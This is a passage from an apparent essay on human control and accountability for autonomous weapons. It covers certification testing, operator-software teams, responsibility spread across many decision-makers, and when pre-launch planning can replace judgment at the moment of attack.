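Cummings uses the helicopter case, which involved a moving, uncertain target, to show how badly people can judge under pressure even when they control the weapon directly. In attacks on fixed targets like the warehouse, she thinks the most meaningful control is probably the final approval of the target, often given days after planning began. The pilot mainly delivers the bomb, which a Tomahawk cruise missile can do without a pilot.

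Her proposal requires people to certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. It also requires rigorous tests showing that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. If a weapon could meet this standard for moving targets, she believes armies would be obliged to use it. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

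The embassy bombing complicates the case for relying on planning, because the planners had time and still chose the wrong building. The weapon's accuracy then only made it more certain that the embassy would be hit. Cummings replies that at least the line of accountability was clear.

Changing conditions also limit what certification can establish. To show with 95 percent confidence that the munition would strike fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles, testers would need to present it with about 3,000 of them without it striking any. The result would hold only for vehicles and conditions like those in the test. If farmers later welded steel plates to their tractors to protect against shrapnel, the army could no longer rely on it much. Cummings acknowledged in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test learned systems for unforeseen conditions. She also thought image recognition was far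 too unreliable for moving targets. Recognition has improved since, but higher test scores don't solve the problem of untested conditions.

Defenders can answer that people also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, and that software only has to do better than they do. A fair comparison then needs a person with a clear picture, enough time and the ability to ask for another view, because almost any software could beat an operator who sees grey blocks.

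Davidovic describes a different problem with certifying the operator and the software together. Operators might keep rejecting correct target nominations because a nearby object looks like a school bus. Developers may then remove the misleading detail from the display. Operators would agree with the software more often and the team would score better, but an operator may not see a real bus that stops there during the war.

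Certificates are more useful when they state the conditions of the test, such as dry weather and unmodified vehicles, and planners use the weapon only under those conditions. They should also expire when engineers update the software or the enemy changes its vehicles, though this depends on someone noticing the change.

### Responsibility spread over many people

If dozens of people share control of an attack, each may reasonably think someone else is responsible for the part that went wrong. Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of an accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. Ekelhof is more cautious. She thinks spreading decisions provides more opportunities for checks, but that accountability could be lost if armies introduce new software without considering how it affects the others in the process.

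An investigator could identify every decision that led to a strike and still find no one who knew enough to prevent it. Suppose the engineer who tested a munition knows that it mistakes bulldozers for armoured vehicles, and the officer who drew the search area knows that it contains a building site. If neither has the other's information, both can do their jobs properly and the munition can still destroy a bulldozer.

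Wood would address this by requiring users to know a weapon's weaknesses, and Umbrello by having planners and engineers work together from the start. An army could go further by making one named officer check the map against the list of the weapon's known confusions before each launch and sign for the result. That officer would also need the authority to change the area or cancel the mission.

### When earlier control is enough

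Planners cannot foresee everything that will be near a target when the weapon strikes. Wood replies that this is true of every weapon, since circumstances can change while a bullet is in the air, and that longer delays require more precautions. This reply works when precautions can offset the risks of a longer delay. A bullet arrives within seconds, but a munition that circles for four hours may attack a vehicle that was in another town at launch. Pausing to request input protects only against changes the weapon can detect. It can easily detect that its time has run out or that it has reached the boundary, but not that the armoured car below belongs to journalists.

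Earlier control can therefore replace judgment at the moment of attack if people have good reason to believe that everything the weapon could strike within its limits will still be a lawful target at that moment, and that any civilian harm would not be excessive. The F-16's attack on the compound may meet this condition, provided the planners have the right coordinates and recent information. A munition that searches an empty desert for half an hour and attacks only a purely military type of radar may also meet it.

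The contested road does not qualify, because tractors, ambulances and buses use it and can arrive after the last report. Planning there can only supplement the judgment of the operator, who needs to see what the planners could not. If the munition can send only a blurred picture, requiring the operator's approval doesn't solve this problem, and the army should choose a safer area or another weapon.
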